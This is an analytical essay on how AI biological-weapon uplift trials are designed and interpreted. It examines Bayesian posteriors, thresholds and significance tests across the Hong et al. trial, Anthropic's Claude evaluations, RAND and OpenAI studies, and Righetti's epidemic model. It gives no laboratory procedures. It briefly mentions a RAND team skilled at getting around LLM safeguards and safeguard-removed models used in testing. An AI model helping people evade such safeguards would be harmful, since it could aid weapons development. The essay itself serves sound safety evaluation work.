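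The estimate also depends on how pooling affects the result for molecular cloning. Nobody can complete the core sequence without cloning, and the LLM arm did slightly worse at it. If cloning resembles the other tasks, it makes sense to attribute this to chance and raise the cloning estimate. The intermediate results offer some support for this, since 28.6% of the LLM arm and 23.7% of the internet arm assembled at least one acceptable piece of DNA. But if LLMs don't help with the final, most exacting part of cloning, the pooled model overestimates their benefit.

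The task results also depended on one another, which makes being ahead on four tasks out of five weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an advantage in the first would produce one in the second. The risk ratio for virus production is 1.54 among all participants but only 1.23 among those who had succeeded at cell culture (14 of 53 against 9 of 42). Hong and colleagues acknowledge that prerequisites, and participants' freedom to choose which tasks to attempt, prevent a clean estimate of the effect on any single task.

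It is also not entirely clear what the 1.32 measures. According to the paper, the team simulated results for each participant and task and then calculated risk ratios, so 1.32 could be the ratio for completing all three core tasks or an average of the ratios for the three. Active Site gives the range, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, directly after the completion rates for the whole sequence, which suggests the first reading. But 1.32 seems low for that reading. Gains multiply along a sequence, so three independent tasks would need an improvement of only about 10% each to raise overall completion by a third, and the same model predicts a gain of more than 10% on a typical single task. If 1.32 is an average, the ratio for completing all three tasks could well be higher.

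If it does refer to the whole sequence, the model narrowed the 95% interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. On the log scale the new interval is about half as wide, a gain in precision that would otherwise have taken roughly 35 completions instead of nine. Nearly all of the narrowing was at the lower end, so the model made it much less plausible that LLMs had badly hindered people but did little to rule out a large benefit. If the log ratio is roughly normal, the one-sided 95% upper bound fell only from 2.2 in the uniform-prior calculation to about 2.1, because the estimate moved up as it became more precise.

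### Counting partial progress

Counting only completions does not distinguish someone who never started a task from someone who failed at the last step. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided each of the four tasks after the warm-up into steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. For cloning, the steps ran from not requesting any materials to submitting two correct pieces of assembled DNA.

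They analysed these records with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. The model places progress on a continuous scale and estimates both the cut-points between steps and how far access to LLMs shifts people along the scale. It expresses this shift as an odds ratio for getting past any given step, which it assumes is the same at every step of a task. Unlike the main model, it treats each task separately, so a strong result on one cannot raise the estimate for another.

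The probability that LLMs helped people progress ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the tasks. This is the trial's best evidence that LLMs gave novices some help, because it uses more of the data on what people did and doesn't depend on pooling. It is weaker evidence that LLMs helped them finish. In cloning, the LLM arm was ahead at the earlier steps and behind at the last, which is hard to reconcile with a single odds ratio for the whole task. For someone trying to produce a virus, getting further before failing may matter little unless they have time to try again.

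Active Site also reports that the LLM arm had higher success at 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through to the end of a task. The comparison also depends on which milestone researchers use. Ten people in each arm reached a separate milestone for virus production, which was partway to success.

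### Does the trial exclude a ratio above 2.62?

Hong and colleagues also used their model to predict the effect on a "typical" task of this kind that was not in the trial, by drawing a new task from the common distribution the model had estimated. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of being above 1. They concluded that the interval's upper bound excludes effects over 2.6.

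The bound is stricter than that wording makes it sound, because the top of a central 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. If the log ratio is roughly normal, the one-sided 95% bound is about 2.4. A doubling or more is still plausible, with a probability of about 13%.

The confidence interval for the primary outcome also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence, and neither figure is evidence for the other. The confidence interval is for completion of three particular tasks and is based on nine successes. The credible interval is for one hypothetical task and is based on the model of all five tasks.

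The prediction for that hypothetical task is weak because it depends on how much the effect of LLMs varies between tasks, and five tasks provide very little information about this. A simple calculation that treats the five odds ratios as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 0.8 for the standard deviation of the task effects on the log scale. A standard deviation of 0 would mean that LLMs help equally with every task, while at 0.8 a task one standard deviation above the average would have more than twice the average odds ratio. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the prediction for a new task. The last column converts the top of each range into a risk ratio for a task that 10% of novices complete unaided.

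| Standard deviation of task effects | 95% range for a new task's odds ratio | Top of the range as a risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 to 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 to 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 to 8.1 | 4.7 |

The five results are reasonably consistent with any of these rows. The full model averages over the possible values, and with so few tasks, its prior strongly affects how much weight the bottom rows receive. A bound of 2.62 is plausible, but another equally defensible prior could produce a noticeably higher one.

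The analysis was also post hoc, meaning the team chose it after seeing the results. Their registered plan was to test the outcomes with Fisher's exact test. Choosing a model afterwards isn't necessarily wrong, and the paper shows the posteriors from all four models so readers can compare them. But the published interval was calculated as if the chosen model were correct, with no allowance for the choice. A team relying on such a bound in a safety decision would do better to specify the model and its priors before collecting the data.

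Even a perfectly estimated bound would apply only to the people and conditions in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The novices worked on separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Luca Righetti, a co-author, writes in an article for METR that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. He is particularly concerned about underestimates, because many participants may be slow to learn to use the models well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. He also notes that the trial tested a single threat, novices doing laboratory work, and that testing whether AI helps teams of experts will be much harder.

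Participants seem not to have got all they could from the models. Forty per cent of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. Yet participants who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture. Each standard deviation of extra model use, measured by the amount of text per session, was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). That interval is too wide to show whether more skilled or persistent users would have gained much more than the average novice did.

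## What does the probability of exceeding a threshold tell a decision maker?

For a typical laboratory task, the hierarchical model from the 153-person trial gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a safety team has decided to add safeguards if LLMs at least double novices' success. The interval includes both 1 and 2, so it doesn't settle whether they do. The team needs the probability that the ratio is above 2, which is about 13%. Anyone can calculate this probability from the published interval, but acting on it is harder because someone has to choose the threshold and decide how high a probability warrants action.

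### From an interval to a curve

The exceedance probability for a threshold t is

E(t) = P(uplift > t, given the data) = 1 − F(t)

where F(t) is the posterior probability that the uplift is t or less. Plotting E(t) against t gives an exceedance curve, which falls from left to right and lets readers look up whatever threshold they care about.

A reader who has only the interval can approximate the curve by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution. The logs of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. The mean lies halfway between them, and the central 95% of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide:

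mean = (−0.301 + 0.963) ÷ 2 = 0.331

standard deviation = (0.963 + 0.301) ÷ 3.92 = 0.322

A doubling corresponds to a log of 0.693, which is (0.693 − 0.331) ÷ 0.322 = 1.12 standard deviations above the mean. About 13% of a normal distribution lies above that point, which is the probability of more than a doubling. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other thresholds.

| Threshold for the risk ratio | Log of threshold | Standard deviations from the mean | Probability of exceeding it |
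|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.03 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.23 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.693 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.82 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.099 | 2.38 | 0.9% |

The approximation comes close to the one point on the true curve that Hong and colleagues published, an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. It is centred on a ratio of 1.39, the midpoint on the log scale, which is slightly below the published 1.42. Centring it on 1.42 would raise the probability of a doubling to 14%. The figures furthest into the tail are the least reliable, because they depend most on the prior and because two posteriors with the same 95% interval can differ widely beyond it.

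### A doubling or ten percentage points?

A threshold can be a ratio or a difference, and the choice can change the decision. For the trial's core tasks (4 successes in 77 with LLMs, 5 in 76 without), a flat prior on the log ratio gave a probability of about 8% for at least a doubling. For the risk difference, the normal approximation needs a different standard error:

SE = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038

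The observed difference is −1.4 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points is (10 + 1.4) ÷ 3.8 = 3 standard errors above it. With a flat prior on the difference, the probability of a rise of at least 10 points is about 0.1%. Uniform priors on the two success rates give a somewhat higher probability, but still less than 0.5%.

The gap arises because a success rate can double and still be small. If the true rates were 3% and 7%, the models would have more than doubled the success rate while adding only four percentage points. On an easy task, the order reverses, as the trial's cell culture results show.

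| Task | Success with LLMs and without | Probability of at least a doubling | Probability of a rise of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2%, 6.6% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Cell culture | 68.8%, 55.3% | 0.01% | 68% |

A success rate of 55% cannot double, so a safety rule with a doubling as its threshold would never be triggered by a task that most people can already do. On a very hard task, success would almost never rise enough to trigger a rule written in percentage points.

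The better scale for uplift is the one that tracks harm. If harm depends on how many people can do the work, that scale is the difference in success rates, because multiplying it by the population gives the number of newly capable people. Among a million people, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 capable people and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 100,000, although both rates double.

### Where the thresholds come from

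Few developers have published a numerical threshold to compare with a posterior, and few have run the trials needed to estimate that posterior. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic had decided that risk would be acceptable at a score ratio of 2.8 or less, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. The observed ratio was 2.53. This was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule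 out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards.

A rough posterior supports that caution. The average scores were 63% and 25%, each with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. With a flat prior on the log ratio, the probability that the true ratio was above 2.8 is 43% if the margin is a standard error, 36% if it is half the width of a 95% interval, and 29% if it is the standard deviation between participants, with nine in each group. None of these probabilities is small enough to treat the estimated ratio of 2.53 as safely below the limit of 2.8.

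The upper limits were less useful because the trial could not have reached either one unless the comparison group had scored lower. With a comparison score of 25%, perfect plans from everyone who had the model would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 75 points.

These ratios also differ from the risk ratios in laboratory trials because they compare average scores, and a plan can score higher and still be unworkable. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so if success means a plan without critical errors, nobody in either group succeeded and the risk ratio is undefined.

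Later trials tested people with more expertise. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the comparison group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also used experts.

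| Model tested | Participants | Average score with the model | Average score without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | 0.668 | 0.34 (implied by the ratio) | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33, including 5 runs by AI alone | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.73 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first warning sign, a ratio of 2. It would have reached 2 if the comparison group had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339. With a flat prior and a standard error between 0.1 and 0.3 on the log scale, the probability that the true ratio was above 2 is 44% to 48%. Reporting only that the result was below the threshold would hide the nearly even chance that the true ratio was above it.

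The choice of comparison group matters just as much when comparing results across trials. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days for the task, twice as long as those in an earlier Opus 4 trial, so the comparison group scored higher. Anthropic therefore calculated each ratio using the comparison group from the same trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier comparison group's score would have given a ratio of about 2.4.

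The tasks, participants and time limits changed between trials, so the falling ratios in the table don't show that the models became less helpful. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. If the rubric still had 18 possible failures, that average would have met the second warning sign from the Opus 4.5 trial, while the score ratio of 1.73 would not have met the first. Reporting only the probability that the score ratio exceeded a threshold would not have revealed this conflict.

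Anthropic defines its central thresholds in 2026 in words rather than numbers. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers significant help for expert-backed teams in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, but applied strong safeguards anyway. Once a developer has taken the precautions that a threshold would require, a more precise probability that the model has crossed it would not change the decision.

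Anthropic set numerical thresholds for one kind of evidence, the grades that more than a dozen experts gave Mythos Preview after testing it. On a scale from 0 to 4, a median of 2 or above would be a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability. A grade of 4 from at least three experts, making up at least a third of the panel, would be a signal of CB-2. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. If we take the panel as 13 people and use a uniform prior, the probability that at least a third of all such experts would give a 4 is (2/3)^14, or about 0.3%. This calculation treats the panel as a random sample, and it doesn't test whether a grade of 4 is the right sign of danger.

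In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited". Readers could more easily compare either judgement with their own tolerance for risk if it came with a probability.

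A small panel would still leave that probability uncertain. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that the newer Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that this conclusion depends heavily on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. If three experts all gave a grade below 4, the same calculation would leave a 20% probability that at least a third of such experts would give a 4.

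Other developers' terms are no easier to turn into a number. Gupta and colleagues find the term "material" uplift in the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models might soon "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI's framework does put a figure on severe harm, which is $100 billion according to Righetti. To use that figure as a threshold for a trial, a developer needs a way to convert uplift into harm.

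### From ten percentage points to an epidemic

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 153-person trial, built such a conversion at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. His model covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that cause an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. It multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

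A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the probability that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. (Righetti's tables label O as the share caught or stopped, but his totals fit only if it is the share who get through.)

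He estimates these quantities separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. In his main scenario, a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and a second study finds that AI helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. The table gives his central values for STEM graduates.

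| Quantity for STEM graduates | Now | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 20 million | 20 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 1% | 11% |
| Operational success (O) | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per year (R) | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Escalation to an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Righetti leaves operational success unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with planning would be offset by the lower initial ability of the extra people who got that far. Across all three groups, the yearly probability rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). He equates the increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which meets the figure he takes from OpenAI's framework. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their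 median estimates were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's web summary attributes those lower figures to Righetti.

The 10-point rise in the trial accounts for only about a third of the modelled increase. Raising L for STEM graduates from 1% to 11% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly probability on its own. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that such a capable AI system would also double PhD biologists' chance of success, multiply the third group's by ten, and double the share of non-PhDs who try, because more people attempt something when they expect to succeed. These assumptions may be reasonable, but an uplift trial of STEM graduates can't test them.

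The success rate and the rate of attempts also multiply each other's effect on expected deaths. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their rate of attempts was raised to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

### Using the whole posterior

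A 10-point threshold can suggest that a rise of 9 points is harmless. In Righetti's model nothing special happens at 10. With his other values fixed, each additional percentage point of laboratory success among STEM graduates adds the same amount to the yearly probability of an epidemic:

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.00000003 × 0.2 = 0.00031, or 0.031 percentage points

An analyst can therefore run every draw from the posterior through the risk model, instead of only checking whether it exceeds 10 points. The trial's core tasks give a posterior for the rise in laboratory success with a mean of −1.4 points and a standard deviation of 3.8. A draw of 4 points adds 0.12 percentage points to the yearly probability, and a draw of 8 adds 0.25. Negative draws count as zero, because an attacker whom the AI models hinder can stop using them. The average gain across all draws is about 0.9 points of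 laboratory success, which adds roughly 0.03 percentage points to Righetti's yearly baseline of 0.15%.

Multiplying the 0.14% probability of exceeding the 10-point threshold by the 0.31 percentage points that a 10-point rise adds gives about 0.0004 percentage points. This is less than a sixtieth of the result of the full calculation, because smaller, much more probable rises account for nearly all of the expected harm.

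The average also depends on how uncertain the study's results are. With a quarter as many participants and the same success rates, the average gain would be about 2.4 points instead of 0.9. A developer that recruited too few people would get a higher estimate of risk, which gives it a reason to run a larger trial.

The result depends on how the analyst applies the trial's findings to the outside world. In the internet arm, 6.6% of people completed the core tasks, but Righetti expects only 1% of STEM graduates to succeed at present. If LLMs multiply success by a similar ratio wherever they are used, the analyst should apply the typical-task ratio to Righetti's 1%. The average gain is then about half a percentage point, and the added risk is about 0.015 percentage points a year. The trial can't show which method is better because it tested only one population.

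A complete calculation would also draw the other quantities at random, as Righetti did in 100,000 simulations. These quantities are far more uncertain than the uplift. His 90% interval for the baseline risk spans a factor of 70, compared with about 3 for the typical-task ratio. Even a perfect uplift trial would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about epidemics in place.

Righetti's central figures for expected deaths, 2,000 a year now and 14,000 with the AI system, are medians of his simulations. Someone who wants to minimise average losses needs the mean, which gives full weight to the few simulations with very high death tolls. If the results are roughly log-normal, his 90% intervals are wide enough to imply means about four times the medians.

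### When to act

Converting a probability into a decision requires a view of what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that uplift is above the threshold. Let a be the cost of acting when it is actually below, and m the cost of failing to act when it is above. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, and not acting has an expected loss of p × m. Acting is the better choice when

p > a ÷ (a + m)

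Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million and that missing a doubling of success would cost $190 million (both figures are invented). The developer should add the safeguards when the probability of a doubling is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. That probability is 13% for the typical laboratory task, so the developer should add them even though the ratio is probably below 2.

The 95% credible upper bound is below the threshold exactly when the probability of exceeding the threshold is below 5%. Under this rule, a developer who forgoes safeguards only when that bound is below the threshold is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed danger is actually 1,000 times as bad, a 95% bound is far too lenient.

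For Claude Opus 4, the lowest of the three rough probabilities of exceeding 2.8 was 29%. At that probability, adding safeguards was the better choice for anyone who thought missing such uplift would be more than about two and a half times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. Few people worried about biological weapons would put the ratio that low, so the decision did not require a precise estimate of how bad either mistake would be.

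The probability in this rule applies to the task and the participants in the study. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot that found no evidence of uplift. All the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on its basic protocols, so a low probability of large uplift there would have been weak evidence about uplift on harder work. Anthropic also calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

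Persistence is hard to reproduce in a trial. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for a year, yet that group accounts for most of the successes he expects from STEM graduates today. An eight-week trial doesn't measure people who would give up sooner or keep trying for much longer. A developer can widen the posterior to allow for these differences, but has to judge how much to widen it because the trial's data can't determine the amount.

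The simple rule also assigns the same loss to every uplift above the threshold. A hypothetical second study with a median ratio of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.617 would give the same 13% probability of a doubling as the typical-task posterior. But its probability of at least a fivefold increase would be about 1 in 220, compared with 1 in 27,000 for the typical task. A developer who saw only the two 13% figures would treat the studies alike, although catastrophe is much more plausible under the second. If harm rises with uplift, the developer should replace the fixed loss m with a loss for each possible ratio and average it over the posterior.

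## Is a posterior more useful than a significance test?

A developer needs a posterior to average losses over the possible levels of uplift. The best-known early uplift studies tested whether uplift was zero. Such a test doesn't show how large the uplift might be, and readers easily take a non-significant result as a sign of safety. But a posterior calculated without real prior information is often little more informative than a good confidence interval, and some significance tests can directly test for a dangerous level of uplift. The value of Bayesian analysis therefore depends on which test it replaces.

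### Two null results in January 2024

RAND and OpenAI published uplift studies within a week of each other in January 2024, and neither found a significant effect. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed LLMs. The teams had seven weeks, and eight experts scored the plans for viability from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

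Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of the time could not help plan such an attack. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND went further in its press release, announcing that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may have overstated the result, because the study covered only planning.

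The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to 0.8 points for the average effect of the two LLMs, which is fairly strong evidence against a large average benefit. The evidence on each LLM alone is much weaker. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and the 95% upper bound on its effect is about 1.6 points. The p-value for this difference was 0.87, but with a flat prior there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that LLM A raised scores by more than a point.

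Mouton and colleagues also recognised that the study could have produced a null result even if the LLMs were dangerous, because the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers or the design may have kept anyone from producing a workable plan. A late-joining team experienced in getting around LLM safeguards earned the highest score, but judging by its chat logs, it seems to have succeeded by reading the scientific literature carefully. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to an LLM, and they are hard to average out with only 12 teams.

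OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, leaving 25 people in each of four cells. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

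Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from OpenAI's GPT-4 trial than OpenAI did. A forum post about the viability of bioterrorism attacks was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. A news summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, said that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk". But OpenAI wrote that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that access to the unrestricted version of GPT-4 may well help experts find information about biological threats.

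These results also went out of date quickly. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their argument shows that the 2024 results were a poor basis for lasting reassurance, but not that they were wrong, since it concerns different models.

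### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

To limit false positives, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 combinations. If researchers ran 50 independent tests of effects that didn't exist, they would have a 92% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations, each p-value had to be below 0.001 to count as significant.

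That would be a strict threshold for groups of 25. A single comparison would have 80% power only if the true effect were about 1.1 times the standard deviation between participants, compared with 0.7 times without the correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction was wrong for this trial. He said it suits a search through many unrelated results without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He added that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect, especially with 25 people in each cell. He called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

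Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main outcome. But OpenAI had not announced a single primary test in advance, so dropping the correction would also have been a choice made after seeing the results. His other evidence is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and that five coin flips have only a 1 in 32 chance of all coming up tails. However, the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants could have skewed every comparison.

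He also points out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. With uniform priors on the two success rates, there is about a 90% probability that GPT-4 helped and about a 65% probability that it at least doubled the success rate, with a 95% upper bound of a factor of 14. These figures are far more informative than "not significant", but they have the same weakness as Marcus's fourfold ratio, because someone picked this task from ten possibilities after seeing the results. A hierarchical model of all the tasks would shrink the estimate of such an unusually large effect.

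Reporting the posterior for total accuracy would have avoided much of the dispute. Suppose the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. With a flat prior, the probability that GPT-4 helped the experts is then above 95%, and the 95% upper bound on the gain is at most about 1.8 points. The posterior does not show whether a gain of 1.8 points would be dangerous. OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be meaningful, and a significance test could not have settled that either, with or without a correction.

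### When the p-value and the posterior agree

The case against Bayesian analysis begins with a simple calculation. Suppose that an estimate of uplift is approximately normal, and let z be the estimate divided by its standard error. On a scale where 0 means no uplift, the two methods give

one-sided p-value = 1 − Φ(z)

probability of positive uplift, with a flat prior = Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The probability of positive uplift is therefore one minus the one-sided p-value. In this case the posterior repeats the information in the test on a scale that is easier to understand.

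The nine completions of the core tasks in the 153-person trial are a useful check on the rule that the probability of a benefit is about one minus the p-value, because the published p-value seems to break it. Hong and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.759 from Fisher's exact test, which would imply a 24% probability that LLMs helped, but uniform priors give 36%.

The gap arises because successes come in whole numbers. If LLMs made no difference, chance would put more than four of the nine successes in the LLM arm 50.8% of the time and exactly four, the observed result, 25.1% of the time. Fisher's test adds the two figures in full. A mid-P value adds only half of the second, which gives 0.508 + 0.125 = 0.634. One minus that is 37%, almost the same as the posterior.

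| Calculation for 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | One-sided p-value | Implied or calculated probability that LLMs helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.759 | 24% |
| Mid-P value | 0.634 | 37% |
| Normal approximation, flat prior | 0.64 | 36% |
| Posterior, uniform priors | – | 36% |

Anyone who reads a one-sided p-value as the probability of no uplift has implicitly adopted a flat prior. For the same reason, an analyst who replaces a test with a flat-prior posterior should not claim to have extracted more from the data. In the 153-person trial, the extra information came from pooling five tasks, and the result was more relevant because it concerned a doubling rather than any uplift at all. A prior based on real evidence could add more information.

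Restating a result as a probability can matter even when it adds no new information. Cell culture in the same trial had a one-sided p-value of 0.059, which counts as "no significant difference", but with a flat prior the probability that LLMs helped with it is about 96%. Few people told only that there was no significant difference would guess that the probability was so high.

### Testing for a dangerous level of uplift

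A significance test can test a hypothesis other than zero uplift. Drug researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. A safety team can do the same, treating successful misuse as the harm. The team assumes that uplift is at or above a dangerous level and checks whether the data are incompatible with that assumption. A small p-value is then evidence of safety, and a small study can no longer pass just because it failed to detect uplift.

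For the trial's core tasks, a doubling lies 1.43 standard errors above the estimated log risk ratio, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.077. The trial therefore does not rule out a doubling at the 5% level, but it does rule out a tripling (p = 0.020). Both results also follow from the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the risk ratio, which is 2.3.

An equivalence test is stricter because the effect has to lie within a margin on both sides. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, both of which must succeed. If the acceptable range runs from a halving to a doubling, the p-value at the lower end is 0.24, so the trial cannot show equivalence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence tests for studies that expect little or no effect. These tests suit a researcher who wants to claim that LLMs make no practical difference,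 but a safety team has no reason to demand proof that LLMs don't hinder attackers.

| Question about the core tasks | Frequentist answer | Posterior, flat prior on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk ratio below 2? | p = 0.077, not shown | 7.7% probability that it is above 2 |
| Is it below 3? | p = 0.020, shown | 2.0% probability that it is above 3 |
| Is it between 0.5 and 2? | p = 0.24, not shown | 68% probability that it is in the range |
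| Is the rise below 10 percentage points? | p = 0.001, shown | 0.1% probability that it is larger |
| What is the 95% upper bound on the ratio? | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With one threshold and a flat prior, a posterior and a significance test lead to the same decisions. Much of the criticism of significance tests in uplift studies is therefore about testing against zero, and a developer could address it without Bayesian analysis by testing against the threshold instead.

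The posterior is still more flexible. An analyst can multiply the posterior probability of 7.7% by the harm from a missed danger to get the expected harm, provided that the flat prior is acceptable. The p-value of 0.077 can't be used this way because it is the probability of such a low estimate if LLMs exactly doubled success. A posterior can also give the probability of a range, as in the 68% above, whereas the only result from the equivalence test is that it failed.

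Frequentist models can also pool tasks, but with only five tasks, a standard version may estimate that LLM effects don't vary between tasks at all, and then treat that estimate as certain when it predicts the effect on a new task. A Bayesian model averages over the possible amounts of variation. Bowyer and colleagues similarly find that, for tests of AI systems, good frequentist intervals exist for simple problems, but Bayesian methods extend more easily to complicated ones.

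### How often would the method be wrong?

A posterior describes what to believe after one study, but a regulator may also want to know how often a method would mislead it over many studies. Bowyer and colleagues judged both confidence and credible intervals by this long-run standard. Each of their experiments used 80,000 simulated tests, 200 for each combination of 100 true success rates and four test sizes.

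Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, contained the true rate too rarely, as the normal intervals did. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary, so uniform-prior credible intervals and Wilson's interval were the best choices. In a second experiment, with questions in related groups, the normal intervals again failed at small sample sizes, even after the standard adjustment for grouping. Uplift trials have a similar structure when each participant attempts several tasks.

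Good coverage on average doesn't guarantee good coverage at every true rate. Suppose 0.01% of novices could complete a task unaided, and 77 of them try. In nearly every such study, nobody succeeds. With a uniform prior, the central 95% credible interval is then 0.03% to 4.6%, which excludes the true rate. A one-sided upper bound would still lie above it. Safety decisions depend mostly on upper bounds, so this failure matters less than it appears, but it shows why a team should test its method on the kind of rare outcome it expects.

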